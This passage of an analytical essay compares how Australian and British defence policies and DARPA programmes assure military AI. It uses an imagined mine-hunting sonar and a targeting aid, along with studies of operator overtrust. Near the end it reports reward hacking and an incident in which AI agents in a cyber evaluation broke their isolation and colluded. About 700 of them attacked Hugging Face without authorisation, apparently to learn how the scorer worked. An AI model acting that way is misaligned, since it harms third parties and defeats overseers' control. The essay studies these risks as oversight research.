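Once somebody has imagined this failure, though, the obvious next step is to put rested and tired operators in a simulator and count the failed missions. Without that test, the department knows the failure is plausible but not how much it matters. The existing matrix has room for a more demanding entry. For the sonar program, the issue might be that it misses more mines on mud than on sand. The action would be to tow the sonar over 300 dummy mines on mud, and the required outcome would be that it misses no more than 30. If it missed more, the navy would not use it on mud. The form does not require such an entry, so the objection still holds for any team that wants to get through the form quickly.

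### What Australian policy now requires

Cyber Daily's *ADF outlines its AI responsibilities as it weighs up benefits* (2026) reported that the department published its current policy in March 2026. The policy requires that the use of AI be lawful, that it follow five principles (on accountability, bias and harm, explainability, human impact, and reliability and security), and that controls be proportionate to the risk. These requirements apply to the department, the armed forces and the Australian Submarine Agency, from research to decommissioning. The Australian Signals Directorate, which handles signals intelligence, follows its own framework.

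The policy is an internal rule, not a statute. The legal duties it contains, including the weapons review, would bind Australia even without it. According to InnovationAus' *New govt AI use policy mandates accountability*, the first version of the Australian Government's general AI policy, from 2024, did not apply to the defence portfolio. The second version, *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (2025), also has exceptions.

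The main new duty is that an identifiable official, the Accountable Officer, must answer for a system at each stage of its life. This officer must document and accept the system's risks, limitations and controls, and pass that information on before handing over responsibility. The officer also chooses how people control the system and makes sure users have suitable training. If the navy bought the sonar program, the officer in charge of the purchase would have to tell the officer who brings it into service about its poor results on mud.

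This provides part of what Gaetjens and colleagues asked for in 2022, though their study may not have led to it. It specifies who is accountable but not how much that person must understand for the arrangement to be fair, so an officer can sign for a limitation that the supplier described in one line.

The policy calls for "robust" testing and for reviews after incidents, but it sets no minimum number of trials and no maximum error rate. It does not list DSTG's method among its related documents, so teams may use the checklist and the matrix, but the policy does not require it. The Australian Department of Defence appears stricter on explainability than the British ministry, which accepts that people may be unable to explain an individual output. Under the Australian principle, the relationship between a system's inputs and outputs "must be traceable". Most systems can comply if that means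 keeping a log of both, but few can if it means showing why a large network turned one into the other.

The policy covers frontier models but requires AI to perform reliably "against well-defined use cases". An Accountable Officer could meet that condition for a language model that only translates manuals. If staff keep finding new uses for the model, the officer will have to either restrict it to listed uses or list and test each new one.

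The 2022 trial of DSTG's method used a hypothetical system, so it cannot show how the method would affect a real purchase. The policy sets out obligations but does not report results. It makes the Defence Artificial Intelligence Centre responsible for developing ways to monitor and assure compliance, which suggests that some of them did not yet exist when the policy came out. Parliamentary committees and the Auditor-General can also examine the department's performance.

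## British policy on accountable risk owners and evidence of dependability

The British directive, JSP 936, links personal responsibility to a scale of risk, so that a more dangerous system needs more senior approval. It came out 16 months before Australia's defence policy, which makes a named officer accountable for each AI system.

The Ministry of Defence does not list acceptable and unacceptable systems. In its cover note, it argues that compliance depends on how a system does something, not on what it does, and that careful work could probably make most concepts acceptable. The procedure therefore has to rule out unacceptable systems, as a list of bans might have done. A hypothetical Royal Navy project to bring the mine-marking sonar program into service shows how the procedure would work.

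### From a proposal to a risk rating

At the outset, the project team must take legal advice and identify its Responsible AI Senior Officer, the leader who oversees how one of the ministry's main organisations adopts AI. The team must also assess the project's ethical risks against the five principles that the Ministry of Defence adopted in 2022:

| Principle | What the team has to work out | Example for the sonar program |
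|---|---|---|
| Human-centricity | Whom the system affects, for better or worse | Divers, ships' crews, fishermen with nets in the channel |
| Responsibility | Who answers for each part of the outcome | Whoever vouches for the image labels; the officer who declares a channel clear |
| Understanding | What each group needs to know | Operators know that the program does worse on mud |
| Bias and harm mitigation | How the data or the model could cause unintended harm | Images from one coast make the program unreliable on another |
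| Reliability | Whether the system performs correctly, copes with odd inputs and resists attack | An enemy cannot easily disguise a mine |

Unlike teams filling in the Australian risk matrix, British teams must identify everyone the system affects, including civilians and the targets of military action, and show that the benefits justify any harm. The principles can conflict, and the ministry leaves each team to balance them for its own case.

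The team then combines impact and likelihood into a single rating, which determines who has to approve the project:

| Ethical risk | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The Second Permanent Under Secretary, one of the ministry's top officials, or exceptionally ministers |
| Major | A department-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments |
| Moderate or minor | The organisation running the project, which may delegate the decision |

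The directive also gives special attention to novel or contentious uses and to AI in "kinetic effects", which broadly means weapons. The sonar program would probably fall outside that category as long as divers inspect what it marks, but it would be included if it could set off a demolition charge by itself.

The rating reflects residual risk, the risk that remains if the safeguards are in place and work as intended. This makes sense for a finished system, but the safeguards may not exist at the proposal stage. Suppose the program misses 10 per cent of mines, and the navy plans a second sweep by a crew that misses 20 per cent. If the misses are unrelated, only 2 per cent of mines escape both searches (0.1 × 0.2). But mud may hide the same mines from both, and if the crew misses every mine that the program missed, 10 per cent escape. A team that assumed 2 per cent might rate the project as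 moderate and keep the decision inside the navy, when the true figure would have sent the decision to a higher level. Teams have to keep managing risk throughout a system's life, so sea trials should reveal the mistake, but the navy may have spent most of the money by then.

Outsiders can't easily check a risk rating because Part 1 of the directive leaves the scoring framework to Part 2, which does not appear to be public. Part 1 also requires project leaders to tell their senior officer about "medium or high risk" systems, but its own scale has no rating called "medium" or "high".

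### Requirements that nobody can trace into the code

Engineers who write ordinary software keep a chain of requirements. The top requirement might be that ships can safely enter a channel after a search for mines. High-level requirements define what the software contributes, such as marking nine in ten mines. Low-level requirements specify how it does so, perhaps by measuring an object's shadow in the sonar image. An auditor can follow the chain down to a line of code and back up.

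The Ministry of Defence acknowledges that machine learning often breaks this chain at the low level. Developers don't write a rule about shadows, for example, because the network learns its own from the images. Cofer's team had the same difficulty with the standard for airborne software. The ministry instead requires a demonstration that the training algorithm and data requirements together meet the intent of the high-level requirement. For projects with a major risk or worse, the team should also record why it chose AI over an existing technology.

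The data thus partly replace a specification. Under the directive, they should be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. The team must keep separate data for training, for its own tests and for verification by a different team.

"Complete" and "balanced" can conflict. A complete dataset reflects how often things occur in the real world, while a balanced one may contain extra examples of rare things so that the network learns them. Suppose half the images in a balanced set contain a mine, and the program marks 90 per cent of the images with mines and 5 per cent of those without. About 95 per cent of its marks are then correct. If only one image in a thousand contains a mine at sea, about one mark in 56 is correct, and the divers spend most of their time checking false alarms such as lobster pots.

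The ministry recommends that when a team splits a dataset into three, each part keep the characteristics of the original. A team that balanced its images before splitting them could follow this advice and still get a misleading verification result. The directive also recommends collecting verification data separately where possible, which would be better for such a team.

### Testing at the edges and beyond them

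The Ministry of Defence requires testing across the whole operational design domain, including its boundaries and realistic edge cases. The sonar program's domain is sand at depths of less than 50 metres, so its trials would need to include mines at 49 metres and sand with patches of mud.

The team must also demonstrate safe behaviour outside the domain. At 60 metres, the most dangerous response may be an image with no marks on it, because the operator would assume the seabed was empty. A safer response would be a warning that the program cannot assess the image, which would require a runtime monitor like those DARPA's Assured Autonomy teams built. The British directive requires technical evidence here as firmly as any DARPA programme does, but it doesn't specify a method for producing it.

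If the navy later retrains the program on muddy seabeds, the team must test both its old and new behaviour, since a network can lose one skill while learning another. Users must take part in these tests. The team must also analyse how the work is divided between people and software, partly to show that there is no "accountability gap". An operator who has to review 2,000 marks in a shift might be responsible for every one but have little real control, and a good analysis would reveal this problem before the navy blamed anyone for a missed mine. For military equipment, the directive refers teams to the ministry's existing human-factors process, although in 2024 that process did not specifically address AI.

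### Handover, use and the annual statement

Under the directive, an operator is not solely responsible for a system's behaviour, which partly addresses the concern of Gaetjens and colleagues about "moral crumple zones". The chain of command for AI governance must name someone responsible for each factor contributing to the outcome, such as the correctness of the training data.

Responsibility for a system moves with it from one organisation to another. If Dstl had built the sonar program, its Responsible AI Senior Officer would have to make sure that the navy had proper arrangements for accountability, and the navy's senior officer would have to "understand and accept the risk" of using it.

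The navy's officer may not be able to do this well. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a report on the senior officers' first year, describes the role as "strategic and facilitative, not operational or technical". These officers do not test or certify systems, and project leaders manage most risks locally. The navy's officer would therefore accept a risk that other people had measured, perhaps without the expertise to question their figures, and would rely heavily on more junior staff to report bad news.

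Once the program is in service, the navy must monitor conditions at sea and the program's performance "at an appropriate rate". If the program starts behaving unacceptably, the navy must take it out of use until someone at the right level has reviewed it. A mine detector's failures are hard to notice because a missed mine leaves no record until a diver or a ship finds it. The navy could occasionally lay dummy mines and count how many the program marks. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* warns that a system that tested well can fail six months into use, and argues that contracts do not yet include the monitoring duty.

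Every year, the executive board of each main organisation must send the Second Permanent Under Secretary a statement of AI ethical assurance, backed by evidence that auditors can check. Documents and images produced with AI must be labelled as such, as the directive's own foreword is.

Thomas (2026), in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*, reports from a freedom of information request that the ministry keeps no central record of such use and leaves individual staff to verify what the AI produces. This doesn't necessarily breach JSP 936, which exempts common office tools when the risk is low and requires AI output to be labelled but not registered. But without a register, if the ministry discovered a fault in a model, it would struggle to find every document that relied on that model.

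### Departing from a requirement

The Ministry of Defence recognises that some AI projects can't meet every requirement, and allows "tailoring". A team that departs from a requirement must assess the added risk and manage it together with the project's other risks.

Suppose the sonar images come from a survey 15 years ago, and nobody recorded who labelled them. The directive requires teams to record the history of their data from the point of collection, which this team can no longer do. The team could list possible faults in the images, such as mislabelled rocks or images from a different sonar, and collect new verification images to check for them. It would then report the remaining risk to the risk owner. This is better than abandoning a useful program or inventing the missing records.

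The directive's weakness is that it doesn't list any requirements as too important to tailor, and its section on tailoring names no one who must approve a departure. The added risk counts towards the overall risk rating, so a serious departure should reach a senior official if the team rates it honestly. In practice, many of the directive's "musts" therefore require a team either to comply or to account for the risk of not complying. That is still stricter than "should". The ministry also forbids using AI for a purpose if the difficulty of assuring the system creates too much risk, and tailoring doesn't exempt anyone from the law.

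### What the ministry has reported since

According to the UK Ministry of Defence, 17 organisations, ranging from the three armed services to the Oil and Pipeline Agency, had nominated senior officers by October 2025. The ministry called its progress "formative". More than half of the organisations had introduced guidance or training on AI ethics, while a minority said they were not yet using AI. The biggest problem across all the officers' statements was a shortage of suitably qualified and experienced staff. Some technical experts were supporting the officers on top of their normal jobs, and the work of turning the policy into usable guidance for particular systems was unfinished.

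The ministry also concluded, from the organisations' statements about themselves, that the level of governance matched the level of AI activity. The public report shows that the governance structure exists, but not whether it has changed any decisions. It doesn't give the number of systems the organisations assessed or how many fell into each risk category, or indicate whether anyone stopped a project. It mentions acting on "the report's recommendations" but doesn't list them.

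Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow's *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (2026) presents a structured review of JSP 936's requirements. It identifies eight areas in which teams would have trouble applying them, the first of which is the adequacy of evidence and argument. PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*, a machine-written summary of the paper, also mentions managing evidence, human interaction with AI, and ethics. According to this summary, the paper concludes that JSP 936 is a foundation for governance but needs better methods, guidance and organisational capability.

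A review of requirements can show where a text is hard to apply, but not how often real projects fail for that reason. Still, Cockburn and Farrow's conclusion is close to what the senior officers reported from inside the ministry, which makes both more believable. Hiring outside help may not solve the shortage of staff. techUK's *Growing the UK’s AI assurance market in defence and security* introduces a study, based on interviews and focus groups, that found limits on both the supply of assurance services and the demand for them.

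The Ministry of Defence promised to review JSP 936 at least every two years, so a review of the November 2024 version was due by November 2026. No newer version appears to have been public by December. Changes seem likely, because in a June 2026 letter the ministry promised a new strategic approach to AI and further work on its legal and ethical framework. In the same letter, it told staff to "be bold", and it's too early to say whether the new approach will make the procedure clearer or just faster.

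### A handbook and a testing arena

Two newer tools address parts of the gap between policy and practice. In 2026 the Defence AI Centre, which helps the ministry's organisations adopt AI, published a handbook for practitioners. Whittaker, in *AI and Defence*, describes it as a guide to the evidence the ministry expects, with templates, checklists and a map showing who does what and when to refer a problem upwards.

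The handbook's main templates are cards, short documents that teams keep up to date. A model card records what a model is for, how well it performs, and its known risks and limits. A system card covers the whole system and its surroundings. For the sonar program, the model card might give the share of mines missed on sand and on mud, and the system card might record the standing order that no ship enters a channel on the program's output alone. A new risk owner would need both cards. The section on law, ethics and governance was still in development when Whittaker wrote, so the handbook was least complete on the subjects where the directive differs most from ordinary engineering guidance.

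The AI Model Arena tests models directly. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Launching the AI Model Arena* announced it in November 2025 as a platform on which up to 100 models could compete at once on military tasks. The British company Advai helped develop it after working with the Royal Navy to compare models from several suppliers. According to Hogan Lovells' *AI in defence*, the Arena went live in March 2026.

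It scores models on performance, reliability, robustness and security. These correspond closely to the directive's reliability principle, but the ministry announced no measure of whether operators understand a model's output or who is accountable for it. Testing a model alone could hardly measure either, since both depend on where and how people use the model.

Chance is another reason to treat the Arena as a first filter. Suppose 100 models are equally good, each giving the right answer 90 per cent of the time. If each is tested on 400 images and their errors are independent, the standard deviation of a score is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 400), or 1.5 percentage points. The best of 100 scores will typically be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, so the winner will score around 94 per cent through luck alone. On a new set of images, it would probably score about 90 per cent.

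The UK Ministry of Defence says that more comprehensive tests will follow before deployment, and that the Arena will ultimately give "the same insight" as more intensive techniques in much less time. That may turn out to be true for choosing which suppliers to look at first, but it seems doubtful for deciding whether to send divers or ships into a channel.

### How much evidence is enough

JSP 936 lists many kinds of evidence but sets almost no quantities. It requires confidence to be "commensurate" with risk, so one team could test its towed sonar on 60 dummy mines and another on 6,000, and both could claim to have complied.

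The Ministry of Defence replies that AI technologies and uses vary too much for detailed prescription, so risk owners have to judge whether the evidence is adequate. This is a convincing reason not to set one figure for everything. A program that sorts leave requests shouldn't have to meet the same standard as one that looks for mines. The ministry's approach is not unusual. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) examined 37 British and EU documents on AI assurance in public services and found that they call for testing and oversight but leave important choices about measures and thresholds to providers and public bodies.

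The directive suggests that a system replacing people or older technology should be at least as good overall as what it replaces. Someone must still decide how much evidence is enough to show this. Suppose experienced sonar operators miss 15 per cent of mines. If a program misses 6 of 60 dummy mines in a trial, its observed miss rate is 10 per cent, but its true rate could still be nearly 20 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence. If it misses 30 of 300, the observed rate is the same, but the upper limit falls to about 13 per cent, which is good evidence that the program misses fewer mines than the operators. The directive doesn't specify the level of confidence or the size of trial required.

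An overall comparison can also obscure poor performance in particular conditions. The program might beat the operators on average because it is excellent on sand, yet miss twice as many mines as they do on mud. The average would then be of little use to a fleet that has to enter a muddy harbour. The risk owner would need separate results for each type of seabed, with enough mines in each.

War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026) urges the British government to invest in safeguards such as mandatory testing and transparency about how it deploys AI. JSP 936 already makes testing compulsory on paper, so the larger gaps are the lack of a minimum for each kind of risk and of published results. The ministry has good reason to keep an enemy from learning how often a mine detector fails on mud, but it could still publish how many projects it had rated,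 delayed or rejected.

The ministry's appeal to context also shows only that different projects should have different thresholds, and every project could still have one. The directive nearly requires this, because performance targets must be "clearly defined" for the operating context and demonstrated with a level of confidence that suits the risk. But it doesn't explicitly require the risk owner to set the target and the number of trials, and give reasons for both, before seeing any results. Without that requirement, a navy that had already bought the program would be tempted to decide, after a disappointing trial on mud, that missing one mine in five was acceptable.

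## One targeting aid assured in both ways

Nobody appears to have publicly applied both DARPA's CLARA methods and the British or Australian procedures to the same system, so this section uses an imagined one. The imagined targeting aid searches drone video for rocket launchers and recommends which ones to strike. It also follows Grosof's rule against striking a target too close to a school bus. His slide gives no distance for the rule, but places it in a "kill web", a network that links sensors to weapons, and lists the parts such a system has to combine, including sensor detection, rules of engagement and the weapon's effects.

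### What the proof covers

Suppose the distance is 200 metres. A detector turns each image into a list of buses and their positions, and the rule then blocks any launcher within 200 metres of a bus on the list. The claim to prove is

for every recommended launcher t and every detected bus b, distance(t, b) ≥ 200 m

The rule only compares distances, so an automated prover can establish this for every possible list. If a later software update breaks the rule, the proof will fail when engineers rerun it. An operator can also see which bus blocked which launcher.

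The commander, however, cares about every bus on the road, including those the detector misses or puts in the wrong place. If the detector can misplace a bus by up to 20 metres, the limit needs to be 220 metres. Movement matters more, because a bus going 50 kilometres an hour travels about 280 metres in 20 seconds. A bus that was well outside the limit when the aid made its recommendation could be next to the launcher when the missile lands. Engineers could allow for this by extending the limit to 480 metres. Neither change helps with a bus that the detector misses, because the rule can't be applied to a bus without a recorded position.

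### The people around the aid

A socio-technical assessment would cover who set the distance, who reviews the output, how much time they have and who may stop the strike. In this example, a brigade commander set the distance on the advice of a lawyer and a weapons specialist, and signed for it. An operator checks each recommendation against live video. She has a minute by day but ten seconds at dusk, when the launchers fire and quickly move off. She can stop a strike without asking anyone.

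Different answers could reveal faults that the proof would not. If the supplier had chosen 200 metres for a smaller warhead, the proof would still hold, but for the wrong distance. If the operator had to phone headquarters to stop a strike, ten seconds would probably not be long enough. A weapons review might also restrict the aid to daylight.

### A thousand scenes by day and at dusk

The figures in this table are invented. Each scene contains one bus that is too close to a launcher.

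| | Day | Dusk |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes with a bus | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Buses the detector misses | 20 (2%) | 100 (10%) |
| Missed buses the operator catches | 16 (80%) | 30 (30%) |
| Buses still in danger | 4 | 70 |

The proof is valid in both columns. The aid blocks the launcher whenever the detector finds the bus, which it does in 980 scenes by day and 900 at dusk.

If the detector misses a share m of the buses and the operator catches a share c of those misses, the number still in danger is

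1,000 × m × (1 − c)

At dusk the detector misses five times as many buses, and the share of those misses that the operator also overlooks rises from 20 to 70 per cent, a 3.5-fold increase. Together these changes make the danger 17.5 times as great. A test of the detector alone would show only the fivefold increase.

The calculation assumes that the buses are stationary, the detector places them correctly, and the aid recommends the launcher whenever the detector misses a bus. It also assumes that the operator stops every strike where she notices a bus and never overrides the rule. Her catch rate applies only to buses the detector has missed, so it already allows for scenes that are hard for both her and the detector.

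Suppose the brigade can make only one improvement to the aid's use at dusk. Better software might halve the detector's misses to 50 buses, of which the operator would overlook 35. Giving her a full minute instead might restore her catch rate to 80 per cent, so that she would overlook 20 of the original 100. On these figures, improving her working conditions would protect more buses than improving the software.

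But she achieved 80 per cent in daylight. If darkness hides the buses however long she looks, an extra 50 seconds might raise her catch rate to only 50 per cent. That would leave 50 buses in danger, and the better software would be the better choice. The two options are equal if the extra time raises her catch rate to 65 per cent. The brigade could measure how much extra time helps by giving operators longer to look at the same dusk scenes.

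Better software might also make the operator less watchful. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review of earlier research in which people over-relied on automation more often when it was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. If halving the software's misses cut the operator's catch rate from 30 to 10 per cent, 45 buses would remain in danger instead of 35. The better software would still be worth having, because even if she caught none, 50 buses would remain in danger, compared with 70 before the improvement.

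### The argument for assuring the component

The algorithmic conception rests on four premises:

1. Harm comes from the behaviour of a component.
2. Engineers can specify the behaviour they want to prevent.
3. They can verify that the component meets the specification.
4. The assumptions behind the verification hold in use.

If all four are true, verifying the component prevents the harm.

Real accidents often have more than one cause. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents with Patriot missiles in 2003 that killed three people. An automated aid made an error, and established practice was to default to the automated settings. Causes other than the machine's error matter because no brigade can buy a perfect detector. Improving the detector is still worthwhile, since a defender of the algorithmic view could argue that the machine's error came first.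 In the bus example, too, all 70 cases begin with a missed bus, and a perfect detector would leave the operator nothing to catch.

The unwanted behaviour seems easy to specify once somebody has chosen a distance, but the rule uses the bus as a proxy for the children. It protects an empty bus that has been parked for a month, and does nothing for children who are walking home or riding in the back of a lorry. The rule can still be worth having, as long as nobody mistakes it for a general protection of civilians. It can reliably prevent one known kind of wrong strike, and it requires somebody to choose the distance before a tempting target appears.

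Engineers have fully verified the rule but not the detector, because, as with the taxiing aircraft, nobody can define every possible image. They can still estimate how often the detector fails. If it misses 100 buses in 1,000 independent trials at dusk, its true miss rate is probably between about 8 and 12 per cent. Giving the commander this figure along with the proof is much better than giving the proof alone, though it still falls short of the assurance claimed in the premise.

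The measurement applies only to conditions like those of the trials. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of a targeting model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in the desert. They also warn that repeated tuning for one setting can make a model worse in others, including settings that were in its training data but that nobody tested in the field. A runtime monitor is the natural safeguard, and for dusk it could be as simple as a light sensor that switches the aid off.

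A monitor would be harder to build for a country where children travel to school in plain white minibuses. A detector trained on yellow buses might miss most of them, and the monitor might not flag the images because they would look like ordinary traffic. A local driver could quickly explain the problem.

### The argument for assuring the whole arrangement

The socio-technical conception also has four premises:

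1. Harm comes from the whole arrangement of machine, people and rules.
2. Accountable people can recognise the risk.
3. They have adequate evidence.
4. They have the time and authority to act.

If these are true, those people can prevent the harm or decide not to use the system.

*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues that examining a system by itself rarely establishes whether its use is permissible, and that the context and the limits on its use usually matter more. One objection is that if every part of the arrangement contributes to harm, nobody knows which part to fix. Simmons-Edler and colleagues, who criticised existing frameworks for relying on broad principles, want regulation to rest on how the models behave. The bus calculation answers part of the objection by giving the detector and the operator separate rates, so the brigade can improve each one. But it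 needs a measured miss rate for the detector, so the socio-technical assessment depends on some of the same technical work.

#### Whether people notice the machine's errors

The premise that people can recognise the risk has the most evidence against it. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked 135 people to recall whether a place in a simulated drone mission held enemies or civilians. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, people reversed their answer 58 per cent of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72 to 54 per cent. The task was deliberately uncertain and was not meant to model real military procedure, so the figures show a tendency, not the rate to expect from trained crews.

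Experts can also miss many errors when checking is their whole task. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's judgements of teaching videos and caught 44 per cent of the errors researchers had planted. They caught 51 per cent of the false positives but 40 per cent of the false negatives, the equivalent of missed buses. At a 40 per cent catch rate, 12 of the buses in the table would remain in danger by day and 60 at dusk.

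People may even learn an aid's mistakes by working with it. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports that people who had worked with a biased AI system kept making its errors after the researchers took it away.

The best evidence against this objection comes from a study by Kahn and colleagues, in which 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and 702 civilians of similar age and education identified aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants gave an answer, received advice from an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. In the easier rounds, where they could check the aircraft's features for themselves, the cadets had a predicted 8.3 per cent chance of following wrong AI advice, compared with 18.2 per cent for the civilians. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) found that civilians reviewing court cases relied on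 some incorrect AI recommendations but caught most of them.

The cadets' result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that their training caused the difference. They took the test in 2025, three years after the civilians, and differed from them in other ways. The experiment also tested only wrong advice, not a failure to warn. When the detector misses a bus, the operator gets no warning and has to spot the bus herself.

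A short course on AI might not help much either. Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including Australia, Britain and the United States. The chance of switching answers after AI advice was 20 per cent among people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent among those with a moderate amount, and 16 per cent among those with the most. Some of that switching was sensible, because the advice was sometimes right, but the pattern is a reason to measure operators' performance after training rather than assume it has improved.

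#### Whether the evidence helps them

Telling operators about a machine's errors doesn't necessarily help them find those errors. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, had 70 novices search sonar images for mines with an aid that was right 83 per cent of the time. Participants who knew how often the aid raised false alarms trusted it more, and their own readiness to report a mine changed less when the false-alarm rate doubled, but they were no better at telling mines from other objects. Overall, participants were 81 to 82 per cent accurate with the aid and 84 per cent without it, once they had practised.

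In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, 131 students chose uncrewed vehicles for missions with the help of an automated adviser. They used its advice more accurately when the display gave more information about the reasons for it, but showing the adviser's confidence did not improve their accuracy. For the targeting aid, marking the parts of the road that the camera cannot see clearly might therefore help more than displaying a confidence of "90 per cent".

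The commander can also use evidence that doesn't help the operator spot buses. If the detector's miss rate is 10 per cent at dusk, the commander has reason to require a longer review or ban the aid at that hour. The operator's catch rate is harder to measure, because the detector leaves her only 20 missed buses to catch in 1,000 daytime trials. If she catches 16, the 95 per cent confidence interval for her catch rate runs from about 56 to 94 per cent. A better detector would miss fewer buses, so measuring her catch rate would take more trials. Testers could create more misses by hiding some of the detector's correct findings, but those buses would probably be easier to see than the ones it really missed.

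#### Whether they can act in time

Time pressure harms visual search. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, accuracy fell from 90.4 per cent under low time pressure to 83.7 per cent under high time pressure, mainly because people missed more of the objects they were looking for. When there was an object to find, accuracy fell by 9.4 percentage points. The invented fall in the table, from 80 to 30 per cent, is much larger, so time pressure alone may not explain it.

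It is less certain that time pressure makes people accept more machine errors. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 people pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds, then the answer of a simulated recognition system that was right 92.3 per cent of the time. When the system was wrong, people's accuracy fell by 44 per cent of its initial level in the two-second trials and by 31 per cent in the ten-second trials. The difference was not statistically significant, and the system made only two errors at each speed. There is firmer evidence that people accepted many errors even when they had longer to look.

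Commanders will also be tempted to shorten the review, since speed is a main reason for buying such an aid. Kahn and colleagues report that an American unit using the Maven targeting system needed only 20 people to match the performance of an earlier targeting cell of more than 2,000. A commander can guard against this by setting a minimum review time. The software can enforce it by keeping the weapon locked until the time is up, and engineers could prove that the lock works.

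Authority also needs limits, because people sometimes overrule a machine that is right. Kahn and colleagues write that the USS Vincennes' combat system correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner in 1988, but the crew rejected the identification and shot it down. In the face-matching study, people using the system were 79 per cent accurate overall, well below the system alone, partly because they overturned its correct decisions. Kahn's team also counted about 45 per cent of the AI-advised trials in both groups as rejections of correct advice, but judging by the number of trials, this probably includes people whose first answer was already right and who had no reason to switch.

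The operator should therefore be able to stop a strike but not to approve one that the rule has blocked. By day, the rule blocks strikes on 980 launchers near buses. If she wrongly overrode it in 1 per cent of those scenes, she would put about ten more buses in danger, more than twice the four that she and the detector both miss. The drawback of this restriction is that the brigade would sometimes have to spare a launcher because the detector had mistaken a lorry for a bus.

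## Which approach anticipated the risks of general-purpose models

The imagined targeting aid has one task, and its users can describe the outcome they fear in a sentence. A general-purpose language model may summarise meeting minutes and rank areas to search on the same day, and its supplier may change it overnight.

An approach can have anticipated a risk in two senses. The first is that its documents described the risk before it appeared in general-purpose models, and did so specifically enough to tell a reader what to look for. A warning about unexpected behaviour is too vague to count, because it covers everything. The second is that its documents provided a control, with evidence that it reduces the risk, and not just an instruction to reduce it.

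The first test depends on when each risk emerged, which can only be dated roughly. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made a general-purpose model available to ordinary office workers, so that is a fair starting point for most of the risks below. Models that can detect when they are being tested became a visible problem in about 2024 and 2025. The clearest cases of AI agents (models that carry out tasks by using software tools) exceeding their authority date from 2026.

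DARPA's Assured Autonomy papers of 2017 and DSTG's ethical method, dated 2020 and released in 2021, predate ChatGPT. JSP 936, AIQ and CLARA came after it, and the British ministry's cover note begins with the "events in 2023" that showed how fast AI was advancing. These later texts cannot pass the first test on the older risks, however well they describe those risks. This is one reason to apply the second test as well.

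### Tasks that nobody has fully specified

In 2017 DARPA quoted a 2015 Pentagon report that called testing every possible state and input "an unachievable goal". DARPA's programme announcement instead called for evidence that a system could meet "explicitly stated functional and safety goals". DARPA therefore saw half of the problem, since it recognised that nobody could test every input but assumed that somebody could state the goals.

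That assumption suited the programme's machines. One of the briefing's examples was an uncrewed ship that had to obey the international rules for avoiding collisions, which were already written down. No such rulebook exists for answering a staff officer's request to "summarise the threat". The scale also differs. The briefing's most ambitious target was a system with 100 dimensions and four to six learned components. If a prompt has 1,000 words and each can be any of 10,000, there are 10⁴⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts. Most are gibberish, but nobody could write down the correct answer to each of the others.

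Devitt and colleagues came closer to anticipating the risks of general-purpose models. They wrote that the table matching every condition to the right response is "intractably large", so engineers cannot list all of an AI system's requirements. Their example was MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play games without being given the rules. Their account passes the first test. On the second, they acknowledged that testing gives only limited guarantees when an adaptive system encounters a situation nobody foresaw.

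By 2024 the Ministry of Defence had listed "imprecise requirements" among the reasons why AI is harder to assure than ordinary software. To address this, a team must define the operating context and restrict the system's behaviour, such as by place, time or function. This can work. For example, if a language model only translates manuals, testers can sample from that task. But the restriction gives up the generality that people wanted from the model.

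The directive's wording also leaves room for argument. Under the part on digital systems, teams "should" identify the operational design domain, but under a later paragraph the approved domain "must" be clearly defined. A team that has bought a general-purpose model and cannot describe its domain would be tempted to cite the first passage.

DARPA has not yet offered a better control. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics, the agency's researchers consider formal verifiers effective only in narrow scenarios and unable to scale to large foundation (general-purpose) models. In its AIQ solicitation, DARPA asks for "mathematical guarantees on performance of generative AI". Such guarantees would be the right kind of control if someone produced them. In December 2025, Kitware still described the programme's evaluation framework as something it was contracted to develop.

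### Acting beyond the authorised scope

DARPA's early ideas seem to have anticipated this risk better. In 2017 it wanted monitors to enforce "hard safety constraints" and simulations to push a learned system into "unanticipated behaviors" before it entered service.

Engineers can limit an AI agent's scope without completely specifying good behaviour. For example, an agent testing the security of six computers might be allowed to contact only those six. That rule is short, and engineers could prove that a gateway enforces it. But the commander also cares about risks the proof wouldn't cover, such as a route around the gateway that the designers had overlooked, or damage the agent did to the six computers themselves.

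Devitt and colleagues described the behaviour more precisely. They wrote that safe AI should avoid harmful side effects and "reward hacking" (earning a high score without doing the intended work), and should have "scalable oversight", so that people can still check its actions as their number grows. They took the list from a 2016 publication by Amodei and colleagues, who were civilian researchers. The Ministry of Defence added in 2024 that teams must consider "inter-system emergent effects and cascaded failures" when AI systems are connected. Both traditions had named some version of the risk before the summer of 2026.

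#### The attack on Hugging Face

From 11 to 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in an evaluation of their cyber skills attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, without authorisation. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, studied the agents' behaviour in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents' main motive was to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

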